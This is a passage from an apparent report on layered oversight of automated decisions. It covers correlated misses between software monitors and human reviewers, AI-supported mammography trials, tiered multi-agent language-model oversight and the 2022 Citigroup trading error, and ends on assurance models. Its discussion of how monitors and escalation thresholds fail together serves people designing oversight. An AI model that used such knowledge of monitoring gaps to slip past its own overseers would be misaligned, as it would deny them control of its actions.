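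*r* is the correlation between the two checks' misses. It is zero if a miss by one check does not change the chance of a miss by the other, and positive if it raises that chance. The square root is the product of the two checks' standard deviations, and it converts the correlation into a share of errors. With *r* = 0.5, the result is 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.183, or about 15 per cent. That is 303 errors a month, two and a half times as many as before, although each check's own miss rate is unchanged.

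In this example r cannot go above about 0.76, because the share of errors that both checks miss can't exceed the 20 per cent that the monitor misses. At that limit, the caseworkers catch none of the errors that the monitor missed. The correlation can also be negative if each check is strong where the other is weak, and at about −0.33 no error would get past both.

Two checks can be correlated without influencing each other at all. It is enough that some errors are hard for both, as in this invented breakdown of the 2,000 errors:

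| Source of the error | Errors | Monitor misses | Caseworkers miss | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed payslips | 1,500 | 60 | 150 | 6 |
| Handwritten payslips | 500 | 340 | 450 | 306 |
| Total | 2,000 | 400 | 600 | 312 |

Within each row, the two checks miss errors independently. The monitor misses 68 per cent of the errors on handwritten payslips and the caseworkers miss 90 per cent, so both miss 61.2 per cent, or 306 errors. Across all 2,000 errors, however, the correlation between the monitor's misses and the caseworkers' is about 0.52. A third check with the same strengths and weaknesses as the caseworkers would find only 36 of the remaining 312 errors. The agency would find many more by ringing employers whenever a payslip is handwritten.

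Breast screening offers a rough estimate of r between people and software. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* used Norwegian records from 2004 to 2021, when two radiologists read every mammogram. Screening found 5,977 cancers. Another 1,812 were interval cancers, which are found after a normal result and before the next screening round. The researchers had AI software score the same examinations. The 70 per cent that it rated least suspicious included only 1.8 per cent of the cancers found at screening, but 34.5 per cent of the interval cancers.

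If we count the interval cancers as the radiologists' misses, and every cancer in the least suspicious 70 per cent as the software's, the radiologists missed 23 per cent of the cancers and the software missed 9 per cent. If the two checks had been independent, about 170 cancers would have been missed by both. The actual number was 625, which makes r about 0.47. That probably overstates the correlation, since some interval cancers grow so fast that there may have been nothing to see at screening. But the software helped least with the cancers that the radiologists found hardest to detect, and an r of 0.5 is not an unreasonable assumption for the benefits agency either.

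### Two ways to connect the monitor and the caseworkers

The calculation so far applies both checks to every decision. In the agency's design, the monitor selects 6,500 files a month and the caseworkers see only those. The table uses ten minutes a case because reading a file takes five minutes, and the caseworker also has to check it against the evidence and record the result.

| | Caseworkers see only flagged files | Caseworkers check every file independently |
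|---|---|---|
| Files a month | 6,500 | 100,000 |
| Hours a month | 1,083 | 16,667 |
| Errors left | 880 | 120 if r = 0, about 303 if r = 0.5 |

In the first arrangement, the 6,500 files include 1,600 of the 2,000 errors. If the caseworkers correct 70 per cent of those, they fix 1,120. That leaves 480 errors that they reviewed but missed and 400 that never reached them. Both the monitor and a caseworker have to catch an error, so the success rates multiply, and 0.8 × 0.7 gives 56 per cent. In the second arrangement, each error has two separate chances of being found, so the failure rates multiply.

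An agency that describes its system as "two layers of checking" could mean either arrangement. If it runs the first but quotes the 6 per cent from the second, it understates its remaining errors by a factor of seven.

The better result takes much more staff time. In the first arrangement, caseworkers spend a little under an hour for each error they correct. Moving to the second removes at most another 760 errors and takes about 15,600 more hours, or more than twenty hours per additional error. Few agencies would spend that much time on every type of decision, but they might for some, such as stopping a disabled person's only income.

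The table also leaves out the new mistakes that caseworkers make. Suppose they wrongly change 1 per cent of the correct decisions they see. If they see only flagged files, they add 49 errors, for a total of 929. If they check everything, they add 980, for a total of 1,100, even if the agency corrects every error that either check finds. On these figures, checking everything leaves more errors than checking only flagged files once caseworkers wrongly change more than about 0.8 per cent of correct decisions, whatever the agency's budget.

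### What the Swedish screening trial found

In most organised European screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram. If they disagree, or if both see something suspicious, discussion or arbitration usually decides whether to call the woman back for tests, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*. The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could decide which mammograms needed a second reading.

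*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women either to the usual double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, about 7 per cent of the total, and one radiologist read almost all the rest. The software also marked suspicious spots in examinations that scored 8 or more, but the radiologists were supposed to read the images before switching the marks on.

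Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They waited two years so they could count the cancers that screening had not found.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
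| Healthy women called back | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings and found 29 per cent more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. This is about the strongest kind of evidence a layered design can have, because the trial was large, randomised and part of a normal screening programme. The result is also a reason not to judge a design by its number of layers, since most women in the AI group had one fewer human reader than women in the other group and were no worse off.

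The evidence that AI support reduced interval cancers is weak. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases". There were 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without, but a difference of that size could easily be chance. The rate in the AI group might plausibly have been anywhere from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The trial did establish that the rate was not more than 20 per cent higher, the limit that the researchers had set in advance.

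About two-thirds of the rise from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent comes from the extra cancers found at screening, and the rest comes from the drop in interval cancers. The AI group had 420 screening and interval cancers in total and the other group had 355, although participants were assigned at random. Radiologists with AI probably found some of the additional 65 earlier than they would have without it, but others might never have caused harm. The trial didn't measure deaths or unnecessary treatment, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, so it can't show how many of the 65 were of each kind.

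MASAI also tested several changes together, so its results don't show how much of the gain came from the risk scores, the marks on the images or concentrating the second readings on risky cases. No group was screened by software alone, so the trial does not measure what the radiologists added. But the radiologists clearly did not rubber-stamp the software's results. They had instructions to call back women in the top 1 per cent of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, and they called back only 39 per cent of these women.

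At least one radiologist read every examination in MASAI, so the trial doesn't exactly match either of the agency's arrangements. Another trial, AITIC, is closer to the first. It tested two strategies on the same 31,301 women: the usual double reading, and one in which nobody read the examinations that software rated as low risk, while two radiologists read the rest with AI support. According to cancer.fr (2026), the second strategy cut the radiologists' workload by 64 per cent and raised the detection rate from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. But it also called back 15 per cent more women, and failed the trial's test for being no worse than double reading on that measure. With AI support, the radiologists found enough extra cancers in the remaining examinations to more than make up for any missed in the unread ones. A benefits agency can't assume it would get a similar result unless its monitor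 also makes caseworkers better at judging flagged files.

How an organisation connects the layers can matter more than which software it buys. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* compared several workflows in one programme. When the AI gave an additional reading, it helped find more cancers, but workload rose by 6 per cent and call-backs by 11 per cent. In a simulation where the AI replaced the second reader on some examinations, workload fell by 44 per cent and call-backs by 6 per cent, but one cancer was missed.

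### Whether a person improves on the machine

Outside screening, the evidence for combining people and machines is less encouraging. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that each measured people alone, AI alone and both together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

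Combining people with AI tended to help where the people were better at the task, but where the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the result worse than the AI's own. In one experiment, people sorted photographs of birds with 81 per cent accuracy, the AI managed 73 per cent, and together they reached 90. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73, and the two together 69. A plausible reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the machine. Tasks that involved making decisions showed losses, while tasks that involved creating something did better.

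A randomised trial of medical diagnosis, too recent for the meta-analysis, fits the pattern. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on written cases and doctors without it scored 74, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 92 per cent, so the doctors with access to it made little use of a very good second opinion.

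These findings are a problem for the second arrangement in particular, because the figure of 120 errors counts every error that at least one check found, and a person who has to merge two opinions may discard the right one. But they don't show that layers are useless. Most of the experiments gave a person the AI's answer and asked for a single decision, rather than using two separate checks with a rule for handling disagreements. The standard of comparison is also demanding. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three things an overseer might achieve: taking over when the system fails, catching its errors, and synergy, in which person and machine together do better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues tested for synergy. An agency may still need caseworkers who fall short of that standard, for example because the software was never given a claimant's letter explaining her situation, or because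 the law entitles her to a decision by a person.

### Layers made only of machines

In *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) built the layers out of software, modelling the system on a hospital. A language model reads a medical question and selects other models for three tiers, in roles such as nurse, physician and specialist. Each gives a risk level, a confidence score, its reasoning and a recommendation on whether to escalate. If any member of a tier recommends escalation, or the tier agrees to escalate after discussion, the case goes to the next tier, which can accept it or send it back with comments. A final model reads everything and decides.

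The system beat ten alternatives, including a single model and several other teams, on five sets of test questions about safety in health care. All of them used the same underlying model. The system's lead over the next best ranged from less than one percentage point to nearly five. The number of models does not explain this lead, since simple majority voting did worse than a single model on three of the five tests.

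Removing the bottom tier hurt performance most, and putting the stronger models at the bottom worked better than other orders. This makes sense wherever the first check determines which cases the later ones see. Even the most senior specialist can't correct a case that the nurse never passed on, just as the agency's caseworkers can't correct the 400 errors that the monitor doesn't flag.

Requests for a human clinician also tended to come when the models' confidence was high, often above 0.9, and they had rated the case as high or critical risk. An agency that escalated only uncertain cases would miss cases like these. It could sensibly send a caseworker every decision to stop a family's whole income, even when the software's confidence is high.

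Kim, Jeong and colleagues also had clinicians give feedback to the system, which raised its accuracy at sorting patients by urgency from 40 to 60 per cent. This suggests that the clinicians supplied something the machine tiers lacked. But the system scored 62 per cent without clinicians on the main test of that skill, so the clinicians probably saw a different selection of cases, and the gain may not carry over. None of this was done with real patients. The researchers also don't report how often the tiers made the same mistake, and without that figure we can't say that three tiers of one model are three layers in Reason's sense.

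### Keeping the layers from failing together

The agency can do several things to bring its results closer to those of independent checks without paying for 16,667 hours a month.

A caseworker who sees only flagged files will never discover an error that the monitor doesn't flag, so reviewers also need a random sample of unflagged files. The agency's quality sample already provides this. About 935 of the 1,000 decisions it checks each month are unflagged, and about four of these are wrong. Four errors are too few to judge the monitor by, but a year's samples would contain about 48. If the reviewers recognise them all, that is enough to estimate that the monitor misses between roughly 290 and 510 errors a month. To make this estimate, the agency only has to report flagged and unflagged files separately. If somebody then raises the monitor's threshold so that it misses 1,000 errors a month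 instead of 400, the monthly sample will contain about ten missed errors instead of four, and a few months' samples should reveal the change.

The layers also need different information, so the caseworker should have the original payslip and not only the income figure that the software extracted from it. It is less clear whether the caseworker should see the monitor's conclusion. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* contrasts MASAI with a Swedish study called ScreenTrustCAD, in which the radiologists could not see the AI's results, and this kept their judgement separate. In MASAI they saw the risk score from the start. Hernström and colleagues did this on purpose, to make readers more careful with high-risk images and less inclined to raise false alarms about low-risk ones. They call it a "beneficial bias" and think it may help explain why MASAI found so many more cancers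 than earlier studies, although those used other software. But readers may be less careful with cases that the software has wrongly scored as safe, which raises r. MASAI's overall results suggest that the gain outweighed this risk, in a setting where the readers were specialists and the scores were good. For an untested benefits monitor, it is safer to hide the conclusion until the caseworker has recorded a view.

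Planted errors, which measure how alert reviewers are, can also measure the correlation between two checks. Suppose the agency sends 200 known errors to both the monitor and caseworkers, without telling the caseworkers which ones the monitor flagged. The monitor misses 40 and the caseworkers miss 60. If their misses are independent, both will miss about 12 of the same errors. If both miss 30, the correlation is about 0.5, and the agency should find out what those 30 have in common before it buys another check.

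Limits on escalation have to match the number of staff. At ten minutes a case, reviewing the 6,500 flagged files takes about seven full-time caseworkers. Suppose a cautious manager lowers the monitor's threshold, so that it catches 1,900 errors instead of 1,600 but flags 21,500 files. The same seven people now have three minutes for each file. Before the change, they corrected 70 per cent of the flagged errors, or 1,120. They now have to correct more than 59 per cent to improve on that total, and if haste lowers the rate to 50 per cent, they will correct only 950. An agency can avoid this by deciding in advance how many files each caseworker may receive in a day and what happens to the rest. Releasing the rest unchecked would defeat the purpose. For refusals, it would be better to stop the software from issuing new ones until the queue is shorter.

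Finally, the agency needs a rule for when the layers disagree. In the second arrangement, the figure of 120 holds only if the agency acts on every error that either check finds. If the caseworker's judgement always prevails, 600 errors remain, the 30 per cent that caseworkers miss. If any objection changes the decision, the agency would overturn the 4,900 right decisions that the monitor wrongly flags. The usual solution is a third opinion, as in breast screening. Even if caseworkers never objected to a right decision, they and the monitor would disagree about 5,660 files a month, and a senior colleague would need another 943 hours to settle them. To save time, the rule could depend on the stakes. One objection might be enough to hold back a refusal, while a small overpayment could go ahead unless both checks object.

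### How the design shifts responsibility

How an agency connects people and software also affects who can fairly answer for the remaining errors. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory of computation to describe what a person in the loop can change. It treats the person as a source that the program consults, and distinguishes three kinds of set-up by how often the person's answer could make a real difference to the output.

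| Set-up | What the person can do | In the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Let the process finish or stop it | The caseworker can release a refusal or block it |
| Endpoint action | Answer one real question at the end, which becomes the result | The software gathers the facts and the caseworker decides |
| Involved interaction | Answer several questions along the way, each of which can change what happens next | The caseworker corrects a payslip, the software recalculates, the caseworker asks about the rent, and so on |

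This differs from the distinction between being in the loop and on the loop, which concerns what happens if the person does nothing. If every letter needs a caseworker's approval, the caseworker is in the loop, but if they can only approve or block the letter, the set-up is still trivial monitoring. "Trivial" refers to the computation, and Chiodo and colleagues accept that stopping a process can be a crucial safeguard. They also warn that the categories are hard to tell apart in practice. Software could ask a caseworker a dozen questions and ignore the answers, so an auditor would have to change the answers and see whether the result changes.

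In trivial monitoring, the people who designed and bought the software have already determined the answer, so the caseworker can fairly be held responsible for failing to stop an obvious mistake, but not for the content of the decision. In endpoint action, she makes the decision herself and bears more of the responsibility for it, provided that the facts in front of her are right. In involved interaction, she has the most influence and learns the most about how the result came about, because each question reveals part of what the software is doing. But when the result is wrong, the cause may lie in any of the exchanges or in how they fitted together. Chiodo and colleagues argue that a set-up that makes a decision easier to explain unavoidably makes responsibility for it harder to attribute.

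That may be too strong, because if the agency records every exchange, a forum can at least see who entered the wrong rent and when. But the log can't show how much each contribution mattered when several were slightly wrong. So an agency that gives its caseworkers a larger part in the decision also needs more detailed records.

Chiodo and colleagues also sort the ways such set-ups fail into five groups: the machine, the workflow, the interface between person and machine, the person, and outside pressures such as unreasonable laws.

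The agency's figures show how a design can move responsibility from one person to another. When caseworkers see only flagged files, 880 errors remain. Caseworkers had a chance to stop 480 of these. They never saw the other 400, so the manager who approved the threshold and chose this arrangement has to answer for them. If the agency makes caseworkers check every file, 280 of those 400 errors disappear and the remaining 120 are attributed to caseworkers. But if the agency supplied seven people to do the full checking, the manager still has to answer for giving them about 39 seconds per file, even though the manager's share of the blame seems to have vanished.

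## A documented test: the Citigroup trading error of May 2022

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London subsidiary meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created an order to sell $444 billion. The bank had both software and people checking its traders' orders. They stopped most of the order, but the bank still sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times what the trader intended.

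Two UK regulators reconstructed what each layer did in the Citigroup error, in places to the second, whereas the benefits agency's figures are made up. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) deals mainly with how the bank managed risk, and the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) deals more with the danger to markets.

### How $58 million became $444 billion

A client wanted to sell futures on a worldwide share index, which would leave the bank exposed if shares fell. To offset part of that risk, the trader set out to sell a basket of the European shares in the index. A spreadsheet tool for building such baskets was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly into the desk's order system, PTE.

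PTE has two boxes for the size of a basket, one for its value in dollars and one for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth nearly $7,700, so the basket came to about $444 billion, spread over 349 shares in 13 countries.

The trader did check the total. But a price feed was down, and PTE used −1 in place of the missing price when it calculated the field the trader looked at. That field showed −58,000,000, which looked like a sale of $58 million. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

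### Hard and soft blocks in practice

At 08:56 a single pop-up appeared listing 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. Fortune (2024) mistakenly reported 711 pop-ups. The list mixed warnings about hard blocks with warnings about soft blocks, which a trader can override. The trader could choose "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings", and chose to override without scrolling down.

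The hard blocks cancelled $248 billion of orders, 58 of the 349 in the basket. They applied to any order for a single stock that exceeded $2 billion or 200 million shares. The soft blocks had much lower limits, including $50 million for a single stock and $100 million for the whole basket, but they stopped no orders. The warning about the whole basket might have alerted the trader, but it was at the bottom of the list and, in place of a total, had a message that PTE could not find the value "due to lack of market data".

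The hard blocks let so much through because they limited the order for each stock separately. With a limit of $2 billion per stock, a basket of 349 stocks could total $698 billion. The average order in this basket was about $1.3 billion, so most of the orders passed.

From 2013, Citigroup's New York desk had a hard block on the total value of a basket, and by 2022 the limit was $4 billion. The London desk had no such block. Its hard block on orders larger than 95 per cent of a share's average daily trading applied only to orders that bypassed the bank's trading algorithms. According to the FCA, either block would have stopped the entire basket if it had applied.

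PTE then asked for a final confirmation, showing 291 orders worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". This mistake is harder to blame on a badly designed list, because the screen showed the correct total, which was more than 3,000 times the intended amount. Habit may partly explain it, since people who see many harmless warnings can easily get used to dismissing them. After an earlier incident, in November 2020, a trader on the same desk had said that traders often received the limit pop-up because of problems with market data and price limits.

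Soft blocks are still useful because some unusually large orders are genuine. As a middle course, a firm can require a second person to approve an override rather than let the trader dismiss the block alone. The UK version of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) lets a firm release an order blocked by its pre-trade controls only for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the release and a designated person must authorise it. At Citigroup, a colleague who had to approve the override would have looked at the figures without already believing that the basket was worth $58 million.

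### From $196 billion to $1.4 billion

The remaining 291 orders went to CitiSmart, the bank's electronic trading system, which rejected seven of them because data was missing or markets were closed. An algorithm then began to execute the other 284 in small portions, on a schedule meant to last the rest of the day. As it sold, four automatic controls in CitiSmart suspended 242 orders.

| Stage | Orders | Value |
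|---|---|---|
| Trader creates the basket | 349 | $444bn |
| PTE's hard blocks cancel orders | 58 | $248bn |
| CitiSmart refuses orders on entry | 7 | $7bn |
| Algorithm receives the rest | 284 | $189bn |
| CitiSmart suspends orders during selling | 242 | $163bn |
| Orders still active when the trader cancels | 42 | $24.6bn |
| Shares sold | Parts of 283 | $1.4bn |

The regulators sometimes give different totals for the same events. The FCA's press release puts the amount blocked at $255 billion, which is the $248 billion plus the seven refused orders. The Prudential Regulation Authority gives $196 billion for the orders in CitiSmart, which is the figure before those seven dropped out. It also counts 65 hard-block alerts, although the hard blocks cancelled only 58 orders. One order could exceed both the value limit and the share limit, so the counts agree if seven orders exceeded both. $189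 billion minus $163 billion is $26 billion, not $24.6 billion, and the $1.4 billion already sold probably explains the difference.

One of the four controls suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by a set percentage. Staff had raised that percentage from 5 to 15 per cent in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices swing sharply, and nobody had reviewed it since. At 15 per cent, it suspended only eight orders. The Prudential Regulation Authority concluded that the bank would have sold significantly less with the original setting.

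The bank sold only $1.4 billion partly because the algorithm sold slowly, which gave the trader time to find the mistake. The slow schedule was part of the trading strategy and wasn't meant as a safeguard. If the trader had chosen a faster strategy, the losses would probably have been larger.

An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4 per cent within five minutes. Sweden's main index dropped 7.9 per cent, according to *One Citi trader's bungled inputting error sparked a flash crash* (Mellor, 2022). The regulators say only that the sales "coincided" with the falls, but Citigroup had accepted responsibility by the next day.

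### Why live monitoring failed

Within six seconds of the first order reaching CitiSmart, 284 alerts appeared on a monitoring screen, one for each order over $25 million. The alerts did not stop the orders, so a person had to act on them. The team that normally watched the screen was on scheduled leave for the bank holiday. One of its posts had also been vacant for a year despite the bank's efforts to fill it.

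At 08:48, eight minutes before the pop-up, the team had handed over to the Electronic Execution desk, which usually monitored orders from outside clients. The desk escalated none of the 284 alerts. Its staff were busy with clients asking why the market was falling, and were phoning other trading desks and reading newswires to find the cause. The monitoring screen linked all the alerts to one desk and one trader at their own bank.

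A separate team watched for signs of disorderly markets. CitiSmart generated 234 alerts about suspended orders, but this team's software filtered out 226 of them. (These alerts are separate from the 284 about large orders, although both regulators also call them "information alerts" in places.) The team emailed the Electronic Execution desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. It got no reply and followed up four hours later.

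The UK version of the regulation requires firms to monitor algorithmic trading in real time, with checks by the trader and by a risk function that doesn't report to the trader. Alerts must appear within five seconds of an event. The European Commission required the staff who receive them to respond "in a timely manner", but set no specific deadline. A firm with very fast alerts can therefore still depend on whether somebody is free to read them.

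The trader found the mistake while checking something else. At 09:07 they opened a risk system to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. They expected it to show that the bank stood to gain from rising shares, with an exposure of about $1.1 billion. Instead it showed an exposure of $800 million in the opposite direction, and the figure was growing. The trader went back to PTE, saw the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 09:10:30, about 15 minutes after entering it.

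This check succeeded because the risk system showed what the bank now held, whereas the warnings in PTE concerned the order, which the trader thought they understood. But nobody had planned it as a check on this order. The trader opened the system to look up a colleague's trade, and might otherwise have opened it much later.

### What auditors and the regulator had already found

Citigroup's internal auditors, its compliance staff and the Prudential Regulation Authority had all reported weaknesses in the bank's controls since 2018.

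| Date | Subject of the internal audit | Rating | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Share trading | Room for Improvement | 88% |
| June 2018 | The trader's desk, Delta One | Room for Improvement | 79% |
| June 2018 | Electronic trading | Limited Assurance | 78% |
| August 2020 | Other share-trading desks | Limited Assurance | 66% |
| November 2020 | Electronic Execution | Limited Assurance | 67% |
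| November 2020 | Delta One | Limited Assurance | 61% |
| September 2021 | Testing and governance of electronic trading (two reports) | Considerable Improvements Needed | No figure |

The August 2020 report came very close to predicting the accident, 21 months before the trader overrode hundreds of soft warnings at once. It found that nobody in the region monitored whether traders had good reasons for overriding soft blocks in PTE, and warned that "erroneous orders may be executed" and could disrupt the market.

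Other findings were reassuring. In June 2018 the auditors described the trend on the Delta One desk as "improving". They judged four of the 19 controls they tested to be badly designed but all 19 to be operating effectively, which is possible because a badly designed control can still work as its designers intended. In November 2020 the auditors found that, in electronic execution, automated pre-trade checks and the monitoring of their alerts were well designed and working.

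The desk's audit score fell from 79 to 61 per cent, but the later audit tested 31 controls rather than 19, so the fall may not reflect a decline. The scores also cover only the controls that the auditors tested. London had no limit on baskets for them to test, and none of the audit findings that the regulator cites mentions its absence. A senior manager could have read every score in the table without learning that New York had a limit and London did not.

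The regulator's criticism was also general at first. In 2019 the regulator told Citigroup that its controls had substantial weaknesses. In August 2020 it wrote to several firms about the importance of automatic blocks on large trades and asked them to assess themselves. Citigroup found weaknesses on all 11 points and listed 59 actions. In January 2022, three months before the error, the regulator was still asking for better preventive controls.

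The bank fixed a significant majority of the problems that its auditors and compliance staff had found during the period, and an outside consultant confirmed some of the progress. But incidents continued. In one, traders who did not know they needed approval changed the maximum order size in a quotation system, as part of about 985 unapproved changes over 14 months.

In another incident, a single fault disabled both a safeguard and its alarm. In January 2021 staff switched off a duplicate check in the software that sends orders to exchanges, and a bug switched off other checks. In May 2022 the software began sending about 600 orders a second for one client's trade, and had generated more than a million by the time staff stopped it. The exchange noticed before the bank did because the bank's alerts depended on a check that the bug had disabled.

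### Who paid, and for what

Citigroup lost $48 million on the trade. Three regulators then fined two of its companies:

| Regulator | Company | Fine | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prudential Regulation Authority | London subsidiary | £33.88 million | Lack of care, weak risk systems and poor organisation; inadequate limits, testing and monitoring of trading systems |
| FCA | London subsidiary | £27.77 million | Lack of care and poor control of its affairs; failure to prevent erroneous orders |
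| BaFin, the German regulator | German subsidiary | €12.975 million | Inadequate limits and failure to prevent erroneous orders |

The UK fines came to about £61.6 million, after both regulators gave a 30 per cent discount for settling. The case was the Prudential Regulation Authority's first enforcement action under its algorithmic-trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), a barristers' chambers with a member who advised the authority. Those rules require suitable trading limits, full testing, proper monitoring and systems that prevent erroneous orders. The FCA applied its general principles on care and control, as well as a similar algorithmic-trading rule, MAR 7A.3.2.

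The missing limit also affected how the FCA calculated its fine. Although the accident lasted minutes, the FCA started from the revenue that desks using PTE had earned in the nine years after New York introduced the block on large baskets in May 2013.

BaFin fined the German company under the country's Securities Trading Act (BaFin, 2024). The company had outsourced the monitoring of its algorithmic trading to London but remained responsible for it (Markets Media, 2024). A benefits agency that buys its software and its monitor from a supplier would need a similar rule to prevent the agency and the supplier from blaming each other.

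Neither UK regulator penalised an individual or named the trader, and their notices do not identify the managers responsible for the London limits, the 15 per cent threshold or the vacant post. Citigroup put the trader on leave, according to American Banker's *Citigroup’s fat-finger trade seen costing bank more than $50 million*. Caproasia's *Citigroup Fat-Finger Trader Received 711 Warnings But Approved the Orders* (2024) reports that the trader has since left the bank.

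The regulators judged the company and left individuals alone, whereas the criminal courts in the Tempe case judged only the operator. That was fairer to the trader, since Citigroup had far more power to prevent the accident. Even so, Sims and Huebner, reporting for Reuters, quote the bank as saying that the matter "arose from an individual error". The regulators accepted that the trader's mistake was the immediate cause, but held that the bank's controls should have stopped the basket. In Bovens's terms, a forum obtained an account and imposed consequences, but outsiders still cannot tell who decided to leave London without a limit that New York had used for nine years.

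### What the case teaches about layers

On 2 May, PTE's hard blocks and CitiSmart's refusals and suspensions together held back $418 billion without anyone having to read a message. The layers that depended on people reading warnings stopped no orders, although one of them had all the necessary information.

The trader checked the basket's value, overrode the warnings and confirmed the order, believing throughout that it was worth $58 million. These three steps amounted to one check, because they relied on the same person and the same mistake and so could hardly fail independently. The same applies to three separate clicks by a caseworker who has misread a payslip.

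Missing market data weakened two checks in PTE. It produced the misleading total and removed the basket's value from the soft warning. CitiSmart handled missing data more safely by refusing some of the affected orders. The benefits agency should likewise send a claim with no income record to a caseworker, rather than process it with a made-up income. The bank holiday was another shared cause. The usual monitors were away, and a large sale can move prices further on holidays because markets tend to have fewer buyers.

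Some of the bank's safeguards had little practical effect. The covering team did not normally watch this kind of order. The software used to monitor for disorderly markets removed most of the relevant alerts. The warning for the soft limit on baskets gave no usable figure, and nobody checked the overrides.

Citigroup had tested its controls one system at a time, never following an order from entry to the exchange. An end-to-end test with a basket that was far too large might have shown that a limit was missing, warnings were easy to override and alerts were being filtered. A benefits agency could run a similar test with a fictitious claim, provided it also tests what happens when staff are away.

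The bank's repairs were quick, and cheap compared with the fines. Within eleven days it had given London a $4 billion hard block on baskets, cut the single-share limit from $2 billion to $250 million, extended the block based on daily trading, and returned the price control to 5 per cent. But the $4 billion limit is still 69 times the sale the trader intended. A basket 50 times too large would pass it and might pass the others, so soft blocks and live monitoring still matter.

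Someone also needs to be responsible for maintaining hard blocks. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten of the firms it examined, which trade with their own money, but some had not clearly recorded who was responsible for those controls. If nobody is responsible for a limit, it can easily stay at an emergency setting for two years, as Citigroup's did.

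### How far the case applies elsewhere

A person made the first error, and the algorithm then followed its instructions. The case therefore tests the checks around an automated system, but doesn't show whether they could catch a bad judgement by a machine-learning model. At $444 billion, the basket was also so large that a simple limit on value can catch it far more easily than an error such as a misread payslip.

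The trader could also see the result within minutes because a screen showed the bank's position changing, whereas a wrong refusal of benefits may not show up on any screen.

Trading firms must by law have limits on order size, live monitoring by someone independent of the trader, and the means to cancel all their orders at once. Organisations that automate decisions about people rarely face rules this specific, and they cannot assume that their own layers of control would work better. But one failure doesn't show how often such layers succeed. The regulators' notices also came out of settlements, so no tribunal tested their account.

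## How assurance differs from monitoring and depends on it

The benefits agency's caseworkers correct 1,120 wrong decisions a month. That figure shows the agency's monitoring finds errors, but not how many it misses. A court, a claimants' organisation or the minister who pays for the software would also want to know how many it misses, and would want evidence beyond the agency's own word.

Monitoring finds bad decisions, and assurance gives people evidence that the monitoring works. BCS, the British professional body for computing, defines AI assurance in *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* as measuring, evaluating and communicating whether systems are trustworthy, safe, secure and working as intended. Because it includes communicating, assurance needs an audience, whereas an agency can monitor purely for its own benefit.

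One activity can serve both monitoring and assurance. When a reviewer finds a wrong refusal in the quality sample, the agency can correct it, which is monitoring, and count it towards an estimate of the error rate, which is assurance. The difference is clearest when the reviewer finds no errors, because the monitoring team then has nothing to act on, while the sample may be the best evidence an outside assessor gets.

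Assurance depends on monitoring for most of its evidence. Without records of flags, overrides and sampled errors, an assessor can examine how the agency designed its checks but not how well they work. The evidence also goes out of date. If a technician raises the monitor's threshold in March, an assessment from January no longer describes the system, and somebody has to notice the change.

Buyers seem to want assurance mostly at the start. Pratt's *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* reports on a summit in Glasgow where assurance providers said most of their work takes place before a system goes live. Clients requested monitoring after launch less than any other service. The evidence they buy is therefore mostly about systems that have not yet dealt with real claimants.

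### Four models of assurance

Organisations use at least four models of assurance, which differ in who assesses what, when, and for whom.

| Model | Who assesses | What they assess | When | For whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three lines of defence | Managers, then a risk team, then internal auditors | The organisation's own controls | Continuously for the first two, at intervals for the auditors | Senior managers and the board |
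| Independent audit | An outside firm or public auditor | Compliance with set criteria, or actual performance | Once or at intervals | A regulator, a client or the public |
| Certification | A certification body | A product, process or management system, against a standard | At the start, with regular follow-up visits | Customers and regulators |
| Assurance case | The organisation makes the argument and independent reviewers challenge it | A specific claim about a specific system | Before launch and after each important change | Whoever decides whether the system may run |

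In the three-lines model, the benefits agency's team leaders run the checks and are responsible for them day to day. A risk team sets rules for the checks and tests whether the team leaders follow them. Internal auditors, who report to the board, then examine both. The auditors know the organisation well and can return often, but they work for it and outsiders rarely see their reports. They may also assess only the controls that exist. Citigroup's auditors, for example, gave the London desk percentage scores but never mentioned that it had no limit on baskets.

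An independent auditor comes from outside the agency. The auditor may have to determine whether the agency followed its procedure or whether the procedure works, and what the audit proves depends on which question the auditor has to answer.

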